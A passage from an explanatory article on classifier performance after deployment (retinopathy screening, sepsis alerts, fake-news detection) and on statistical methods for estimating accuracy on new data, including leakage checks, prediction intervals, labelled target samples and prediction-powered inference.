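Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, performed well in a test in Thailand before clinics there began to use it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes the test. All 25,326 photographs in it were clear enough to grade, but a nurse in a busy clinic can't always take a photograph that clear.

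Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work, and that image quality was one of the difficulties. This kind of study can reveal problems that a collection of clear photographs leaves out, but it doesn't produce an accuracy figure to compare with the earlier one.

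An invented example shows how much unclear photographs can matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have severe disease, that 20% of photographs are unusable in both groups, and that the system has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96.4% on the rest. It finds 39 of the 40 severe cases with a usable photograph and wrongly refers 27 patients without severe disease. If the clinic sends home the patients with unusable photographs, it misses another ten severe cases, and sensitivity across all 50 severe cases is 78%. If it refers them all to a specialist, it catches those ten but also unnecessarily refers 190 patients without severe disease, seven times as many as the system wrongly refers.

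The system can still do well in use with a suitable procedure. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, where the system graded photographs on the spot. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, and an unusable photograph was one of the accepted reasons for referral.

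More than 600,000 patients in India have had the same kind of automated screening. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients. The sensitivity and specificity in the example above are the study's figures for severe or worse disease. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy.

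Both studies also addressed a gap in most field data. A clinic normally learns whether the system was right only about the patients it refers, because nobody re-examines the others. In Thailand, specialists reviewed every photograph, and in India, the random sample included patients the system had cleared. Many of the researchers in the Indian study worked for Google, whereas the sepsis studies came from hospitals that use Epic's software. Few classifiers are studied in either way. A tool that a hospital or website built for itself may never be tested in a published study, so these results can't show how often deployed classifiers fail.

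### Changes over time

A classifier that works when a hospital installs it may stop working later. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply at those hospitals when Covid-19 arrived. More alerts don't necessarily mean more mistakes, since severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis. But staff have to respond to every alert, and the threshold a hospital chose before the pandemic may have produced more alerts than its staff could handle.

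A test set collected before the change can't measure its effect, however many hospitals contributed data. Deepfake detectors have the same problem because new generators keep appearing. People who commit fraud or spread disinformation also want to avoid detection. Chandra and colleagues limit access to their dataset partly because someone could use it to develop deepfakes that detectors miss. Pneumonia detectors don't face this risk, so their performance after deployment is a poor guide to how long a deepfake detector will stay accurate.

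### When members of the public write the prompt

The systems discussed so far are trained classifiers. A prompted model can fail in another way if its users decide what information it receives. In an experiment that Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in 2026, members of the public used language models to make decisions about medical scenarios. The models did well when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did poorly.

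A written medical scenario includes the symptoms that matter, but a person describing an illness may leave one out, mention it too late or misunderstand the reply. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it is given the decisive symptom and 40% of the time when it isn't. If users mention the symptom in 70% of conversations, the model is right in about 79% of them. If users then act on three-quarters of its correct answers and otherwise choose wrongly, they make the right decision 59% of the time, even though the model's accuracy on complete scenarios is 95%.

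Testing on new scenarios would not reveal this loss, because they would be just as complete as the old ones. The loss is also little guide to how a prompted model would perform when sorting social media posts or hospital notes automatically, since it would receive each text unaltered, under a prompt fixed by the developer. The problems found in trained systems are more relevant to that use. Like them, a prompted model would lack a blood count that the laboratory hadn't finished, and its alerts could change what doctors record.

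## How to estimate performance on data not yet seen

Scores on several datasets give a range for how well a classifier may do on the next one. The range is usually wide, but a developer can narrow it a great deal by labelling a few hundred items from the setting where the classifier will be used and testing it on them.

### The population and the cost of errors

A performance estimate needs a defined population. For a website that screens posts, this might be every English post that users submit over the next six months, including very short ones and those that contain only a link. The site's owner also needs a labelling rule that settles cases, such as satire, that are labelled differently across existing datasets. A quick way to test the rule is to have two people use it to label the same 200 posts. If they disagree about 30 of them, no classifier can match both people's labels on more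 than 85% of the posts, and the rule needs more work.

The choice between two classifiers depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the site receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 1% are fake. Classifier A has 90% recall and 95% specificity, so it misses 10 fakes and raises 495 false alarms. Classifier B has 70% recall and 99% specificity, so it misses 30 fakes and raises 99 false alarms. A is more accurate on a balanced test set (92.5% compared with 84.5%), but B is more accurate on the site's own posts (98.7% compared with 95.0%). A misses 20 fewer fakes but raises 396 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed fake does the site more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

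### Removing leaks

Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches a classifier during development, which can raise its score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage and cites reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

| Type of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer tests the classifier on its training items |
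| Preparing all the data together | The developer copies rare items to balance the classes, then splits the data |
| Choosing features on all the data | The developer picks the most predictive words with the test labels included |
| Duplicates | The same article is in both the training set and the test set |
| A feature the classifier shouldn't have | Blood pressure drugs predict high blood pressure |
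| Later data in training | The classifier learns from articles published after the test articles |
| Related items | Images of one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test items | A test for autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Duplicates are the easiest of these to quantify. If 20% of the test items have copies in the training set, a classifier that gets all of those right and has 75% accuracy on new items will score 80%.

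Preparing the data in the right order prevents several of the leaks. A developer can first remove duplicates and near-duplicates, then split the data so that all items from one author or patient stay together and the test items come last in time. After the split, the developer can fill in missing values or select features using only the training data. Statisticians call repeated splitting of this kind block cross-validation. Leaving out whole datasets applies the same idea with larger blocks, but the developer still has to check for items that two datasets share.

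Outsiders may not be able to detect a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predict civil wars and found leakage in every one that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, some features were stand-ins for civil war itself. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone, and once they were corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

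### An interval over datasets

After removing leaks, the developer can test the classifier on each available dataset after training it on the others. The prompt, the threshold, the training settings and anything else that depends on labels must also be chosen without the test dataset. These choices can affect accuracy a lot. Fomin's probe, which reads a language model's activations, was 43% accurate on the HarmBench dataset and 71% on the LLMail dataset when it read them at the last word of the user's message. When it read them slightly later, just before the model's answer, its accuracy was 65% on HarmBench and 29% on LLMail. A developer who chose the position that scored best on one dataset would have overestimated the probe's accuracy on the other.

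The results are K scores, one per dataset, and the question is where the next score is likely to fall. Suppose that all K scores and the new one are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean of the K scores has variance σ²/K, and the new score has variance σ² of its own, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/K). Since σ is unknown, the developer uses the standard deviation s of the K scores instead. To allow for the error in s, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives way to a larger one, t, from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval is

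mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K).

In the fake-news comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, DeBERTa's scores on ten left-out datasets had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With ten datasets, t is 2.26, so the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh is 0.60 ± 0.31, or about 0.29 to 0.91. DeBERTa could plausibly do very well on that dataset or worse than guessing.

This prediction interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. The confidence interval is for the average over many datasets, but a user has only one. Testing on more datasets would narrow the prediction interval only up to a point. It extends 4.97 standard deviations on each side of the mean with three datasets, 3.04 with five, 2.37 with ten and 2.14 with twenty, and it never gets below 1.96. Even with unlimited datasets, DeBERTa's interval would be about ±0.25, because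 its performance varies that much between datasets.

Qwen3-32B, the prompted model, has a mean of 0.73 on the same datasets and almost the same standard deviation. The formula gives an interval of 0.42 to 1.05, but no model can score above 1. One remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert the endpoints back, which gives 0.35 to 0.95. Qwen's likely scores are higher than DeBERTa's, but its interval is just as wide.

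Real collections of datasets rarely meet the assumptions. Four of the ten fake-news datasets are about politics, so the ten are not independent samples of fake news. Any two of the DeBERTa models, each trained on nine datasets and tested on the one left out, also shared eight training datasets. Most importantly, researchers choose datasets that are public and well known, and next year's posts on a particular website are not a random draw from that pool. The interval is therefore a rough guide, and probably too narrow for a site whose posts are unlike those in any of the ten datasets.

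A simpler calculation does not assume a normal distribution. If the new dataset is like a random draw from the same pool, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest and the same chance of scoring highest. The range of existing scores, 0.44 to 0.83, therefore has a 9 in 11 chance (about 82%) of containing the next score. Reaching 95% this way would take 39 datasets, and few tasks have that many.

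### A labelled sample from the target

The other way to deal with variation between datasets is to measure accuracy on the target itself. Suppose a developer draws 200 items at random from the site's own posts, people label them, and the classifier is right about 170, or p = 85%. The 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is ±5 points here, compared with ±31 for DeBERTa's interval over datasets. (Hoeffding's inequality gives ±10 points for 200 items, because it allows for the worst case at every accuracy.) Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 50 items give ±10 points and 800 give ±2.5. The first 200 labels are therefore by far the most valuable.

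The items have to be a random sample of everything the classifier will receive, not just of posts that users have reported or posts from a single day.

Recall is much harder to measure than accuracy when positives are rare. If 10% of the 200 items are positive, the recall estimate rests on only 20 items, and at 85% recall its margin of error is about ±16 points. At 1% prevalence, the sample would contain about two positives.

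Labelling flagged and unflagged items separately helps estimate precision more than recall. If a classifier flags 585 of 10,000 posts, including 90 of the 100 fakes, a sample of 200 flagged posts measures precision well. The ten missed fakes are among the other 9,415 posts, and a random sample of 300 of those will probably contain none. Finding none only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1%, which would be 94 missed fakes. The sample is therefore consistent with a recall from 49% to 100%.

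*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to use a model to help choose which items people should label. The researcher can give items a higher chance of selection if the model's confidence is low, then correct for the unequal chances. For example, an item that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. This can give a narrower confidence interval than a plain random sample with the same number of labels.

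Running two classifiers on the same items also makes it easier to choose between them. Suppose one classifies 170 of 200 items correctly, the other classifies 160 correctly, and only one of them is correct on 30 of the items. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is ±5.3 points. With a separate sample of 200 for each classifier, it would be ±7.4. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same advantage in comparisons of translation systems. With human ratings alone, using separate texts for each system raised the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

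### Adding labels from a model

People may be able to label only 200 items while a language model can label 20,000. Treating the model's labels as correct would give a very narrow interval around an answer that may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use the model's labels safely. The researcher uses the human labels to measure the model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model-based estimate.

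Let Y be the quantity of interest for an item, such as 1 if the classifier got it right and 0 if not. People determine Y for n items. A judge, which may be a language model, gives its own answer f for those n items and for N others that nobody has labelled. The estimate of the average of Y is

(average of f over the N items) − (average of f − Y over the n items),

and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

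Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the classifier's answers on 20,000 unlabelled items. It also accepts 180 of the 200 answers that people have checked, but people accepted only 170. The judge wrongly accepted 14 answers and wrongly rejected 4, so it overstates accuracy by (14 − 4) / 200, or 5 points. The corrected estimate is 85%, with a margin of ±4.1 points. The human labels alone give a margin of ±4.9 points. The judge alone gives 90% ± 0.4 points, a range that excludes the corrected estimate.

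The gain is small because the judge's errors vary a lot from item to item. *PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving the judge's answers a weight λ:

(average of Y over the n items) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items).

Setting λ = 0 gives the human estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ depends on how closely f and Y vary together. In the example, it is about 0.72, which reduces the margin of error to ±3.9 points.

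*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones, using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's answers and the human ones. An R² of 0.5 halves the number. For yes-or-no labels, a researcher can calculate R² from the prevalence and the judge's recall and specificity. The judge in the example agrees with people on 91% of items, but its R² is only 0.37, so it would save only about 37% of the human labels. Agreement is high partly because most of the classifier's answers are right, and a judge that accepted every answer would agree with people 85% of the time.

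Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, used the remaining scores to build intervals for the difference between two translation systems, and checked how often those intervals contained the true difference. Intervals based only on a language model's scores should have contained it 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. Combining those scores with a small number of human scores brought the figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

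The method is less reliable with very few labels, because the researcher has to estimate λ from those same labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version does better than human labels alone only when the correlation between the judge and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. They also show that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels determine both λ and the margin. Their remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two estimates.

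The correction also requires the 200 human-labeled items to be a random sample of the new data. If they come from an old dataset, the labels measure the judge's errors there, which may differ from its errors on the new data. The developer also should not use the 200 items to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the other 20,000.

### Estimates without labels

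When a developer has new items but no labels for them, the best-known methods estimate performance from the classifier's confidence or from agreement between several classifiers.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Confidence can be the probability the classifier gives to the class it chose. Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of held-out items from its original dataset. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those items fall below, say 0.72. If 25% of the new items fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 75%. The estimate is correct if the share of new items below the threshold equals the share the classifier gets wrong, even if they aren't the same items.

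Garg and colleagues tested this method on image and text datasets, with shifts that included artificially corrupted images, rebuilt test sets and new subpopulations. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It fails when a classifier makes more mistakes without becoming less confident. For example, a classifier that relies on a news agency's dateline may be just as confident where the dateline is misleading. A new labelling rule has the same effect, because changing a satirical article's label doesn't change the text on which the classifier bases its confidence.

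No method can avoid this weakness entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the available data also determine the new data's correct labels. In their example, the same unlabelled items are consistent with two kinds of shift, and the classifier's error depends on which one occurred.

In a simpler version, a classifier flags a post as fake if it contains a certain word. Half the posts in the old dataset are fake, and the word occurs in 90% of the fake posts and 30% of the real ones, so the classifier's accuracy is 80%. The word occurs in 60% of all posts in the old dataset, but in 36% of posts on the new site.

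| What changed | Accuracy on the new site | Precision on the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Fake posts became rarer but look the same (label shift) | 72% | 25% |
| The word became rarer but is equally good evidence (covariate shift) | 83% | 75% |

A developer would see the same 36% in both cases, however many unlabelled posts they had. An estimate made without labels has to assume one of these answers or some other one. Labelling 40 of the flagged posts would be enough to distinguish a precision of 25% from one of 75%.

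Disagreement between two classifiers sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, without any assumptions. When they disagree about an item, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the new items, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both may be wrong about the same items. *Agreement-on-the-Line* uses how agreement changes from the old data to the new to estimate how accuracy changes. This works only if agreement and accuracy follow the same trend, so it fails when classifiers share a shortcut and continue to agree where the shortcut is misleading. It is also unsuited to data like the tissue images from new hospitals, where accuracy on the old data hardly predicted accuracy on the new.

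Both methods are harder to use with prompted models, which often give a one-word answer without a confidence score. Comparing several prompts for one language model is also a weak check, because the prompts tend to fail on the same items. For either kind of classifier, label-free estimates work better as a warning that something has changed than as a replacement for labels.

### Training, prompting or both

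Which approach to try first depends on the available labels, the expected shift and the number of items to classify.

| Situation | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No labels from the target | Prompted model, with the labelling rule in the prompt | The model may apply its own idea of the classes |
| A few hundred labels, and a source that changes little | Classifier trained on some of them | Its score may fall if the source does change |
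| Many labels and millions of items a day | Small trained classifier | Nobody may notice a gradual decline |
| New topics or sources every month | Prompted model, or a classifier retrained often | Each change requires new labels for testing |

In each case, the developer should compare the first choice with at least one alternative on the same random sample from the target. Someone who can label 400 items could use 200 to train a classifier or choose a prompt, and keep the other 200 for the final test. Training on all 400 may improve the classifier very little. Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained DeBERTa on 200 and then 400 items from each of six fake-news datasets, and its average score was 0.79 both times.

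The number of items matters because a large language model usually costs more to run per item than a small trained classifier. Suppose a training set costs $2,000 to label and the prompted model costs $0.001 more per item. The trained classifier becomes cheaper overall after two million items. A site with a million posts a day would reach that number in two days, but a site with 10,000 posts a day would take more than six months, and by then the classifier might need new training labels.

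### Thresholds and checks after launch

A classifier may still rank new items well when its old threshold no longer suits them. If only the prevalence has changed, the developer can correct the scores with arithmetic. For example, a classifier trained on balanced data might give a post a 90% probability of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the site's posts are fake, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. To flag only posts that are more likely fake than real, the developer would have to raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.99.

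This works only if the original probabilities were accurate and the posts in each class look the same as before. Otherwise the developer needs labelled items from the target. To catch about 80% of the fakes, the developer can collect 40 labelled fakes at random and set the threshold so that 32 of them score above it. With only 40 fakes, recall on later posts could easily be 12 points above or below 80%. Testing the new threshold on the same 40 fakes would also give a biased result.

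An estimate of accuracy becomes outdated as the incoming data change. One way to keep it current is to label a fresh random sample at regular intervals, including items the classifier didn't flag, without showing the labellers its answers. Suppose a site's classifier was 85% accurate at launch, and the site labels 100 items a month and investigates whenever the classifier got fewer than 78 right. If accuracy falls to 75%, the chance of triggering an investigation is about 71% in the first month and 92% within two months. If accuracy hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month, or roughly one in four over a year.

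A site should also retest the classifier whenever someone changes the prompt, the labelling rule or the underlying language model. Using a fixed set of labelled items each time lets the site separate a change in the model from a change in the posts, although the set gradually becomes less typical of what users submit.

### What a report should state

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with specific arguments for why each type of leakage is absent. A reader who wants to know how a classifier will do on other data also needs the following:

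- where the items in each dataset came from, when they date from, and which datasets share sources or items
- the labelling rule of each dataset, including what it does with borderline cases such as satire, and the share of positives
- the score on every dataset left out of training, with the worst one named, because an average can hide a score no better than guessing
- the standard deviation over datasets and their number, from which a reader can calculate the prediction interval
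- for a prompted model, the exact model version and prompt, how many prompts the developers tried, and which labels they used to choose among them
- precision and recall at the threshold in use, and how the developers set that threshold
- the result on a random sample from the place where the classifier will work, with its size, its date, its margin of error and the number of items the classifier couldn't process
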